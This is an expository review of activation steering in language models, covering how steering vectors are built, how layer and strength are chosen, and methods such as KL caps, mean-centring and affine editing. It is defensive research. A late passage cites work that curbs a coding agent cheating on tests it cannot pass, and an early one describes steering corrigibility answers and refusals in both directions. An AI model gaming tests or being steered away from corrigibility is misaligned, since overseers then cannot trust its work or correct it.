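# Automatic and adaptive choice of layer and strength in activation steering

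## How activation steering works and why its settings are fragile

Activation steering changes a language model's output by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. In the most common form, an operator adds a precomputed vector to the activations at one point in the computation, which shifts the output toward some behaviour, such as more flattery, fewer refusals or a more formal tone. The method takes little compute, and an operator can switch it on or off between requests. It has two main settings, where to add the vector and how strongly, and the results depend heavily on both.

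### The residual stream and the steering vector

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small 2023 model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers. The vector's value at a given layer is called the activation, h. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token.

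Many behaviours correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. The usual way to find such a direction is to run the model on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that lack it, record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract:

v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

This is the difference-of-means steering vector. To steer, the operator changes the activation at the chosen layer during each forward pass:

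h ← h + αv

The number α is the strength. A positive α pushes toward the behaviour and a negative one pushes away from it.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that activations with the behaviour average (2, 1) and those without it average (0, 1). Then v is the difference, (2, 0), and α = 0.5 moves any activation by (1, 0). An activation at (0.4, 3) moves to (1.4, 3), which leaves the second coordinate, unrelated to the behaviour, unchanged. At α = 1 the push equals the whole gap between the two averages. At α = 5 it is (10, 0), far beyond anything in the examples, and the later layers receive an input unlike those in training. A vector half as long needs twice the α for the same push, so a value of α from one paper means little in another.

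Most later work uses contrastive activation addition as its baseline. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023; cited in many later papers as Rimsky et al.) built their vectors from questions with two possible answers, A and B. Each question gave a pair of prompts that were identical except for the final letter. They took the activations at that letter and subtracted one prompt's from the other's, which cancelled the question itself. Averaging the differences over many pairs cancelled much of the remaining noise. When steering, they added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

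They tested seven behaviours on two Llama 2 chat models. On the 13-billion-parameter model, α = 1 raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer, the one that accepts changes to the model's goals, from 0.57 to 0.83, and α = −1 lowered it to 0.45. The probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.56 at α = −1, as intended, but it also fell to 0.60 at α = 1, which should have raised it.

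### Finding the settings by sweep

Nobody can yet determine the right layer and strength by inspecting a model, so researchers try many and keep the best. Panickssery and colleagues looked for the layer first, steering at every layer with α = 1 and α = −1 and measuring the effect on 50 held-out questions. Steering had the largest effect at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one.

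Two findings may help explain why steering works best in the middle layers. Activations began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the network, and when the team applied the layer-13 vector at other layers, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The team suggests that by that point the model may already have used the information the vector alters.

The researchers varied the strength only after fixing the layer. Both GPT-4 and human readers judged that large multipliers made the model's free-form answers worse, so the researchers kept to a modest range. They acknowledge that, because they had compared all the layers at one multiplier size, they could have passed over a layer that works best at a larger or smaller one.

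A full sweep tests every combination of layer and strength, but it takes many runs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 layers at five strengths each (1, 2, 3, 5 and 10), which makes 110 steered runs for one behaviour on one model. Its multiple-choice tests covered five behaviours and three models, for a total of 1,650 runs, each over 50 validation questions. Multiple-choice runs are quick because the model only has to produce one letter per question, whereas open questions require it to write out full answers that must then be graded. The best layer often differs between behaviours and between models, so the sweep has to be repeated for each new case.

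The effect of the best setting varies widely. On questions about myopic reward (taking a small gain now over a larger one later), the best setting raised the share of answers showing the behaviour from 24% to 98% in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. On sycophancy questions, the best setting raised the share from 86% to 88% in Llama-3.1-8B, a difference of one answer out of 50.

Researchers therefore simplify the search. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, chose one layer for all its models and datasets by comparing α = 1 with α = −1, then retuned the strength for each model, dataset and type of vector. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) started with two layers that earlier work had recommended. The researchers tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 on five randomly chosen questions, then varied the strength around the best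 setting in steps of 0.1. At each stage, they kept the setting that expressed the trait most strongly among those with an average coherence score of at least 75. This keeps the amount of compute manageable, but five questions provide weak evidence for choosing among ten settings.

### What the measurements capture

That coherence floor is there because a sweep finds whatever its score rewards. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, give a vivid case. They steered Llama-3.1-8B toward humour and sycophancy together by plain vector addition, held the strength fixed and moved the vector from layer to layer. A second language model, acting as judge, scored the traits from 0 to 10. The score was 0.7 at layers 4 and 28 and peaked at 6.1 at layer 16, where coherence fell to 50 out of 100 and the text was largely gibberish. A sweep on the trait score alone would have picked layer 16.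 (Ghasemi and colleagues are promoting a rival method, and a gentler push at that layer might have done better; they did not give each layer its own strength.)

For free-form text, researchers therefore need a judged behaviour score and a separate quality check. Language models can do this judging at scale, and their judgments agree fairly well with people's. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a small OpenAI model to label steered outputs and compared its labels with human annotators' labels on a sample of 600. Cohen's kappa was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

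A judge can also rate fluency, or researchers can estimate it with perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A sharp rise in perplexity usually means that steering has damaged the text, but low perplexity doesn't guarantee fluency, because a sentence repeated over and over is very easy to predict.

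Steering can damage a model's other abilities, so researchers test for this separately, often with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects. Panickssery and colleagues found that the average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with steering at strengths of 1 and −1.

Multiple-choice tests allow a finer measure of the steering itself. The simplest is the shift in answer probability, but probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. Many studies therefore use the gap in log-probability between the answer that shows the behaviour, y₊, and the one that does not, y₋:

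m = log p(y₊) − log p(y₋)

The quantity m equals the difference between the two answers' logits. If the model is choosing only between these answers, adding 1 to m raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises a probability of 95% only to 98%.

Steerability, a common measure in this literature, comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They compute m at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and define steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the results. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength adds 2 to m. A negative slope means that raising the strength lowers m, and Tan and colleagues call such an input anti-steerable. The slope does not show whether the model's answer changed. If m rises from −6 to −4, the slope is positive, but the model still picks the same answer.

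### One vector, one setting, many inputs

Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, but Tan and colleagues examined how a steering vector affects each input. They assembled 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of model-written questions about a chatbot's opinions, personality and attitude to power, with 1,000 questions per behaviour. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test. After a sweep over layers, they used layer 13 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, a larger model from Alibaba, in all later experiments.

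Steerability varied widely across inputs within every behaviour. In one corrigibility dataset, most inputs clustered around a high value, while for myopic reward they fell into two separate groups. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector pushed them the wrong way even though its average effect was positive.

The answer format explained some of the variation in how well the steering vectors worked. They worked better when the target answer had a particular letter, or was "Yes" rather than "No", even though the letters and words were balanced in the training examples. The letter that worked best differed between datasets, and for many datasets this bias left most of the variation unexplained.

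Tan and colleagues reran the layer sweep on the datasets where steering worked worst, to check whether a badly chosen layer was the cause. The same layers worked best in almost every case, and changing the range of strengths didn't alter the broad pattern either. These checks rule out a better single layer for a whole dataset, but not a better layer for each question. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) later found that the best layer does vary from prompt to prompt.

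The results on changed prompts were more encouraging. When the team inserted instructions for or against the behaviour, steering mostly still worked on the datasets where it had worked well before (rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), though the effect was weaker on average. The two models also largely agreed on which behaviours were steerable, with a correlation of 0.77, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the behaviour or its dataset. The study's main results come from two models that are now old. They also all rely on multiple-choice questions, so the exact shares may not hold for written answers.

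A follow-up, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), narrowed down the cause using 36 of these datasets and the same Llama model, steering mostly at α = 1. About a third of all samples moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Seven ways of writing the training prompts made little difference. Steering was more likely to succeed when the individual pairs of examples agreed on a direction. In the two-dimensional picture, if one pair differs by (2, 3) and another by (2, −3), their average is (2, 0), which describes neither pair. Changing α cannot correct the direction of such a vector, which limits how much better settings can help.

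Even when the direction is good, a fixed steering strength can be wrong for some inputs. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that adding a fixed vector takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present. For example, adding (1, 0) to an activation at (0.2, 1) moves it a little past the midpoint between the averages for examples with and without the behaviour. Adding the same vector to an activation at (1.8, 1) moves it beyond the average for examples with the behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) suggests, as one hypothesis for the failures, that inputs may need different strengths, so one fixed value leaves some of them unchanged and pushes others outside the range the model can handle.

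Fan and colleagues measured how narrow the usable range of strengths is. They generated 1.42 million steered outputs from three newer small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts, and had the judge mark each one as under-steered, successful or over-steered. The success rate rose with strength and then fell. Its average over all the strengths they tried was between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and the type of vector. That average includes strengths that nobody would choose, but the success rate across all concepts was low at every strength. Some concepts went from no effect to broken text within a small range of α, while others could be steered successfully over a wide range. The usable range also varied by prompt, but less than by concept.

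Useful values of the steering strength α also did not transfer between models. On two of the models, vectors from a trained classifier needed roughly 20 times the α of difference-of-means vectors. On the third, the classifier vectors worked at values more than 20 times smaller than on the other two. Differences in vector length may explain some of this, but an operator who copies a strength from one model to another will still steer too weakly or too strongly.

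Steering methods other than vector addition also vary in effect between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that many models did not improve and some got worse.

### Where, how hard, and whether

The standard recipe fixes one layer and one strength for every input. A more general rule lets each of them depend on the input x:

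h ← h + g(x) α(x) v, at layer ℓ(x)

Here ℓ is the layer to steer at, α is the strength, and g(x) is a switch, either 0 or 1, that determines whether to steer a given input at all. Ordinary steering keeps ℓ and α constant and leaves the switch on. Gadgil and colleagues distinguish choosing the layer from choosing whether to steer. Conditional methods leave some prompts unsteered, while their own method steers every prompt but varies the layer. The distinction between choosing the strength and choosing whether to steer is less sharp, because a strength close to zero amounts to not steering. If the vector pushes an input in the wrong direction at every layer, the remedy is to turn steering off for that input or use a different vector. Reducing the strength is more likely to be the right fix when the output becomes repetitive.

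A method that chooses layer and strength automatically should work reliably on prompts that were not used to tune it. The share of inputs that steering moves in the wrong direction matters as much as the average effect. The method should also do little harm to the model's prose and other abilities, and leave few settings for a person to tune. A method that replaces α with a threshold, a target angle and a decay rate still requires a sweep if all three need a fresh search for every model and behaviour.

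## Choosing the strength: theory and quality limits

Researchers set the strength by trial and error partly because they had little theory of what raising it should do. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive how the output of a language model far simpler than a real transformer changes with the strength α, then check the predictions on eleven real models. Their theory explains why the usable range of strengths is limited and why it shifts from prompt to prompt. It gives no formula for the best α, and most practical methods look for the strength at which text quality starts to drop and stay below it.

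### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model keeps only the last step of a language model. It stores a vector h for each context (the text so far) and multiplies h by a matrix W to get a logit for every token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The model has no attention or stack of layers, and training can place each h anywhere.

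Taimeskhanov and colleagues also simplify the language by assigning every token to exactly one concept, which in their example is lower-case, upper-case or Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from a single concept, and a token is more probable after a context of its own concept than after any other. They assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words.

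The steering vector v is the usual difference of means. Its effect on a token z depends on a quantity they call the log-odds:

M(z) = (average of log p(z) after contexts with the concept) − (average of log p(z) after contexts without it)

M(z) is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all the others.

Steering changes the logits from Wh to W(h + αv), which equals Wh + αWv. Because v is a difference of averages, Wv is the average of the logits after contexts with the concept minus the average after contexts without it. Under perfect training, a token's logit is log p(z) plus a constant that depends on the context but not on the token. So Wv adds M(z) to the logit of token z, along with a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels in the softmax. The steered logit is therefore log p(z) + αM(z), again up to a constant, and taking exponentials gives

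p_α(z) ∝ p(z)·exp(αM(z))

In words, steering multiplies each token's original probability by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

### What happens as the strength rises

The following numbers are an illustration, not data from any model. Suppose that three tokens have unsteered probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 and log-odds of 0, 1 and 2, so that the last two belong to the target concept. The final column gives the rise in cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next. (Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy.)

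| α | First token (M = 0) | Middle token (M = 1) | Last token (M = 2) | Target concept | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.87 |

The middle token's probability rises to about 0.51 near α = 2, then falls to about 0.25 at α = 4, even though the token belongs to the target concept. A token gains probability only while its M exceeds the average M of the steered distribution, and that average rises with α. In this example, the average passes the middle token's M of 1 at α ≈ 2.2, after which the middle token loses probability to the last one.

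Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this rise and fall is typical. Each token's probability has a single peak, except that tokens with the highest M keep rising and tokens with the lowest M keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. So there should be a range of α in which the concept becomes more likely while several different words can still express it. This range depends on the unsteered probabilities, which depend on the prompt. If another prompt gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001, the middle one would peak at about α = 3.4 instead of 2.2.

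The total probability of the target concept never falls as the strength α increases. It follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A score for the concept alone is therefore a poor guide to strength. Between α = 3 and α = 4 in the table, the concept gains only 0.07, while one token ends up with almost three quarters of the probability.

For small α, cross-entropy rises in proportion to α²:

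rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · (variance of M) · α²

The variance is over tokens drawn from the unsteered distribution, averaged over contexts. In the example it is about 0.19, so steering worsens prediction by roughly 0.001 at α = 0.1 and 0.004 at α = 0.2. The effect is small at these strengths, but doubling α quadruples it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms overall prediction. This follows partly from the theory's assumption that the model already matches its data perfectly, which means steering can only make it worse.

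Real transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. When αv is much larger than everything else in the stream, the rescaled vector points along v regardless of the prompt. As α grows, the next-token probabilities therefore approach fixed values that depend on v but not on the prompt, so cross-entropy levels off.

### Tests on real models

The 11 models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them toward 12 concepts, such as joy, evil, sycophancy and coding. In the main set-up, they built each vector from 500 generated texts with the concept and 500 without it.

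The results matched the token-level prediction well. Of the eight most probable tokens at α = 200, most had peaked in probability at some lower strength, and a few rose throughout. At middle and late layers, many of these tokens were related to the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" when steering toward joy. At early layers, the dominant tokens were often unrelated to it. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around α = 0 in all the models and flattened at large strengths.

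The sigmoid matched the experiments less well. For each strength, the team generated 32 completions of each of 12 prompts and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present. They concluded that the prediction was "more often true than false". The curves were messier for harder concepts such as lying than for joy, and they were also messier for early layers and for Llama 2. In some cases a punctuation mark became the most probable token, and the output degenerated before the concept became dominant. The curve for evil in Gemma 3 1B rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge model had classified as evil, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of that rise.

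*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar curve by assuming that steering adds an amount proportional to α to the log-odds that the model answers in line with a given persona, and that examples of the persona in the prompt also add to these log-odds. On yes-or-no questions for five personas, this formula predicted Llama-3.1-8B's average answers at strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. It held only for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. If the two effects do add in this way, a strength tuned on prompts without such examples will be too high once a conversation already contains the behaviour.

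Other researchers find a hump-shaped curve instead of a sigmoid. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 and scored each answer for the trait, coherence and relevance. The trait score peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. A minority of traits, mostly related to formatting or style, benefited from stronger steering. The success rates reported by Fan and colleagues also rise and then fall as strength increases.

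These findings probably differ because the judges counted different things. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told theirs to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, while Fan and colleagues required a coherent answer to the prompt. The sigmoid therefore describes how often the concept is mentioned, and the rate of usable text is more likely to follow the hump-shaped curve.

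### Stopping before the text breaks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing α in two steps. The first is to find the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, for instance because a few tokens receive nearly all the probability or because the text no longer depends on the prompt. The second is to search between zero and that strength for the value that makes the output express the concept most while keeping the loss of quality, measured for example by the rise in cross-entropy, below a set limit.

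This narrows the search but leaves much of it to the operator, who still has to generate text at several strengths, decide what counts as degenerate, measure the concept, set the budget, and repeat this for each new vector or layer. Garreau (2026) listed an "actionable choice of α" as future work in *Towards understanding steering strength*, a talk on the same research.

Others already use rough versions of the first step. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts each validation sample at α = 15 and lowers the strength by one until the output stops repeating itself. It then uses the average of these limits for all test prompts. This needs only a check for repetition, not a judge. But an average is a strange choice for a safety limit, because if half the prompts break at 8 and half at 12, a strength of 10 breaks half of them. *Understanding and Mitigating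 Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tests strengths between −2 and 2 and keeps the largest one up to which steering performance is still rising. The behaviour peaks at that strength, but the prose may already have suffered.

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, avoid the averaging problem by searching afresh for every input. Their system rewrites a text in the style of a given author. It starts from a base strength and steps upward until the output repeats itself or runs to the length limit without ending, then backs off. If the base strength already fails, it steps downward. A finer search within the valid range picks the α with the highest score:

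score = (α × length of the output) / (1 + penalty)

The penalty grows as the steered probabilities depart from the unsteered ones and as they concentrate on fewer tokens.

The team compared this search with fixed strengths on development data from Reddit, using Llama-3.2-3B. Among the fixed strengths, style similarity peaked near α = 0.5, and similarity of meaning to the original text dropped sharply beyond that. The search matched the best style score, 0.48, and kept the meaning score at 0.69, a better combination than any fixed strength gave. However, each strength it tries requires a new generation, and the operator has to set three penalty weights, a range and a step size. The score also rewards greater strength without checking whether the output matches the target style, although the team's results show that increasing strength can reduce style similarity.

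### Capping the change in the next-token distribution

A cheaper check looks at the probabilities for the next token, before the model has written anything. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the unsteered distribution P and the steered distribution P_α:

KL(P ‖ P_α) = Σ P(z) · log( P(z) / P_α(z) )

The KL divergence between the unsteered and steered models' output distributions is zero when the two agree, and it grows quickly when steering removes probability from tokens that the unsteered model favoured. In the simplified model, its average over contexts equals the rise in cross-entropy, because the unsteered model matches the data. A cap on KL therefore limits the loss of quality, and an operator can compute KL for the prompt at hand without reference text.

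*Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies such a cap to language-model agents that act step by step in simulated households, shops and laboratories. It builds a steering vector from an agent's past successes and failures on similar tasks, then tries a fixed list of strengths and keeps the largest for which KL(P ‖ P_α) is at most a threshold ε. The selection rule is a simplified version of Dynamic Activation Composition, a 2024 method that adjusts the strength during generation. Selecting the strength took about 130 milliseconds, nearly twice the 71 milliseconds needed to process the prompt.

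The complete system raised Qwen3-8B's average score over four benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3, while ordinary contrastive activation addition lowered it to 22.8. The two methods use different vectors as well as different strengths, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the cap.

Someone still has to choose the threshold. In the three-token example, with whole-number strengths from 1 to 4, thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 give α = 1, 2 and 3. A threshold should carry over between vectors and models more easily than α does, because KL measures the change in the output regardless of the vector's length. (Setting the strength as a fraction of the activation's length is another way to get comparable units.) But the right amount of change depends on the behaviour. If a model almost never swears, its probabilities have to change a lot before it does, so a threshold low enough to preserve the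 quality of its prose may also prevent the swearing.

A low KL does not show that steering has worked, either. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports a small test of steering a model's output to a chosen target. All seven successful runs had a KL below 12, but so did 12 runs counted as failures, three of which were correct answers that the scoring had missed. A high KL could rule out a setting, but a low KL was weak evidence of success. A check on the next token also cannot detect a loop that begins a hundred tokens later.

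*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) replaces the cap with a penalty. It looks for the intervention that maximises a reward for the desired behaviour minus λ times the KL divergence over the whole response. This allows a large change if the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty is harder to compute than the cap because steering alters the earlier words on which each later probability depends, so the method uses an approximation. The operator has to choose λ instead of ε.

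### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues trained a classifier, SteerBoost, on their labelled outputs to predict from the start of an answer whether the full text will be under-steered, successful or over-steered.

The model writes up to six tokens with steering on. It then processes the same tokens with steering off, so any difference between the two sets of activations comes from the steering. SteerBoost compares them at four token positions and seven layers, starting with the steered layer. Its inputs include α, the length of the steering vector, how far the activation moved, whether the movement still points along the vector, and how the last two change from token to token. A set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, turns these inputs into a probability for each outcome.

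Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on 120 concepts and held out the other 30. They report macro-F1, the average across the three outcomes of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. For difference-of-means vectors, it was about 0.80 on new prompts with familiar concepts and between 0.69 and 0.72 on the unseen concepts. The classifier caught 87% to 93% of over-steered outputs but mistook 20% to 37% of successful outputs for under-steered ones. Damage apparently shows up early and clearly in the activations, while the difference between too little steering and just enough is harder to detect.

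On familiar concepts, the classifier can reach much of this accuracy without the activations. For Llama-3.2-3B, a version given only α and the vector's length scored 0.78, against 0.80 for the full version. On unseen concepts, the simple version dropped to 0.64 and the full one to 0.72, so the activations help more when the operator has no earlier results for a concept.

To choose a strength, SteerBoost runs this short test at each of 45 candidate values and ranks them by predicted chance of success. It then writes full answers in that order and stops at the first one the judge accepts. With up to 20 full answers allowed, it reached about 98% of the success rate of an oracle that tries all 45 values, while generating about 11% as many tokens. A simpler method, which tries strengths from lowest to highest and also stops at the first success, needed about two and a half times as many tokens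 as SteerBoost.

The procedure speeds up the search for a strength, but it may still generate and grade 20 answers for one prompt, and it relies on the same judge that supplied the training labels. Its success rate is 98% of the oracle's, but fewer than 98% of prompts succeed, because no strength works for some combinations of prompt and concept. Surface features such as emojis or upper case were the hardest targets. Averaged over all strengths, steering toward them succeeded in only 7% to 15% of attempts.

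None of the models had more than about 3 billion parameters. Generating the labelled data took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs for each combination of model and vector type. That much computation makes sense for an operator who will steer one model toward many concepts, but much less for someone who needs only one vector.

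## Changing the operation: mean-centring, projection and rotation

Some problems with steering come from the edit itself, h ← h + αv, which a search for a better α leaves unchanged. The vector can contain a component unrelated to the behaviour. Activations can differ in how strongly they show the behaviour before steering. Their norms also tend to grow with depth, so adding the same vector has less effect in later layers. Changing the edit can remove each of these problems, but it usually adds another setting to choose.

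### Removing the shared offset

Some behaviours, such as writing a fantasy story, have no obvious opposite, so there are no contrasting examples to subtract. The simplest steering vector is then the average activation over examples that show the behaviour. This vector works badly because a language model's activations share a large offset from zero in one direction, whatever the text is about.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation on the target text as

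x = a·f + b + noise

Here f is the direction of the behaviour, a is how much of it the text shows, and b is the offset. If the noise is independent between examples, averaging over many examples cancels it and leaves a·f + b. Averaging over general text gives roughly b. Mean-centring subtracts the second average from the first, leaving a·f.

Suppose the offset is (0, 10), fantasy stories add (2, 0) and sports stories add (−2, 0). The two averages, (2, 10) and (−2, 10), point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.92, even though the genres' contributions are opposite. Steering with the fantasy average adds five units of offset for every unit of fantasy, and no choice of α changes that ratio. Centring removes the offset, leaving (2, 0) and (−2, 0).

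Something similar happens in real models. At layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all had the same five best-matching tokens without centring, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the top five included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

The steering tests are now mainly of historical interest because they used GPT-2 and other models from 2023 or earlier. When GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments, a centred vector built from affectionate text reduced toxicity more than an uncentred one built from the same text. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the team added vectors meant to trigger simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. Centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15, with most of the gain on capitals and English-to-French translation.

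Centring did not help at every layer, and the degree of offset at a layer did not seem to predict the benefit. Centring also did not determine the strength. For story genres, the team used layer 3 with a multiplier of 60 in GPT-2 Small, but layer 25 with a multiplier of 3 in Llama-2-7B. Mean-centring adds little when an operator already has contrasting examples, because both averages in a difference of means contain b and the subtraction cancels it.

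Subtracting an average cannot remove an accidental difference between the target examples and the rest, such as a difference in topic. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2, by drawing about 90% of the training examples from a single cluster of topics. The vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.85, and its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306.

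Their remedy is to measure how widely each concept's activations spread in every direction around the common centre, keep the k directions in which the target's spread minus r times the average spread of the other concepts is largest, and project the centred vector onto them. In the test with the planted topic, this brought the score to 0.543, close to the 0.583 from deleting the known topic direction. The method also beat six other steering methods on all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, although a plain instruction in the prompt did better on AxBench.

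The method behind this gain adds two settings, k and r. The team tuned both, along with the strength, separately for each concept, and kept the layer fixed for each model. On Llama-3.1-8B, fixing k and r at default values lowered the AxBench score from 0.78 to 0.61.

### Setting the coordinate

Even a clean vector has uneven effects if activations start from different places. Let u be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and let p = u·h be the activation's coordinate along it. Adding 3u turns coordinates of −1 and 2 into 2 and 5, so the gap between the inputs stays. The alternative is to set the coordinate to a chosen value c:

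h ← h + (c − p)u

With c = 3, both activations end at 3, and everything perpendicular to u stays as it was. (Clamping a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many learned directions, follows the same idea.)

Choosing c raises the problem of the offset again. An older technique, directional ablation, sets the coordinate to zero to remove a behaviour, but zero is not necessarily neutral. If examples without the behaviour average 5 along u and examples with it average 7, a coordinate of 0 lies far outside both groups.

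Affine concept editing, the method that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* introduced in 2024, measures the coordinate from a reference average instead. (An affine function is a linear function plus a constant.) With v as the difference of means, and m as the average activation without the behaviour, the edit is

h ← h − (part of h along v) + (part of m along v) + αv

In the example, α = 0 puts every activation at 5 and α = 1 puts every activation at 7. The strength now sets a target value, which is the same for every prompt.

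The researchers tested the edit on ten models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and measured how readily each model declined requests. With plain addition, the result depended on the prompt as well as on α. With the affine edit, the curves for different types of prompt were much closer together, although α values slightly below 0 and slightly above 1 worked better than 0 and 1. The reference point made the clearest difference in Hermes Eagle, a recurrent model that wrote nonsense under directional ablation and coherent text under the affine edit.

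The researchers still chose the layer by hand, reading steered outputs and picking one near the middle of each model. A bad choice produced either no effect or nonsense. *MidSteer* (2026) is a more general affine method that can also exchange one concept for another. It also depends on the choice of layer, because the edit works only if the original concept is linearly detectable in the activations there.

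Setting the coordinate is not always better than adding to it. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that, of all affine edits that give one group of activations the same mean as another, a shift by the difference of means makes the smallest mean squared change. This shift corresponds to α = 1. It preserves the differences within the group, whereas setting the coordinate erases them and any information they carried. An operator who wants to nudge a model towards formality may prefer to keep those differences, but getting the same behaviour on every prompt requires giving them up.

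### Editing only past a threshold

A compromise is to change the coordinate only when it crosses a threshold τ. The table shows four operations applied to the same two starting values.

| Operation | New coordinate | Start at −1 | Start at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 | p + 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Set to 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor at 1 | the larger of p and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cap at 1 | the smaller of p and 1 | −1 | 1 |

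*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a floor, called "activation capping", to keep chat models in their usual assistant persona. The floor applies along a direction that separates this persona from other characters a model can play. The researchers computed the coordinates of 912,000 responses along this direction and compared four percentiles of these coordinates as thresholds. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off and was close to the average for ordinary assistant responses.

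With the best settings, the floor cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four benchmarks. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings on the same tests. They also found that they had to edit several layers at once. After testing different positions and widths for the range of layers, they chose 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

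Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, use a cap to stop a coding agent from cheating on tests it cannot pass honestly. They apply it at layer 35 of Qwen3.5-27B, only at tokens whose coordinate along a "hacking" direction exceeds a threshold τ. This reduced cheating without a comparable loss of ability and disturbed the activations less than adding a vector at every token. A stricter threshold has a stronger effect but alters more of the model's reasoning.

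A threshold is easier to choose than a strength, because an operator can set it from the coordinates of ordinary text. But the coordinate is only a proxy for the behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how a model's persona drifts during long coding sessions, tried to reverse the drift in Qwen 3 32B by pushing activations back along the same assistant direction. As the strength rose, the coordinate recovered smoothly, but the judge's score for the model's manner fell slightly. An operator therefore has to check the text as well as the coordinate. The study steered at layer 32 alone and tried only four strengths, including zero, so its result does not contradict the benefit of a floor across several later layers.

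### Measuring strength against the activation's length

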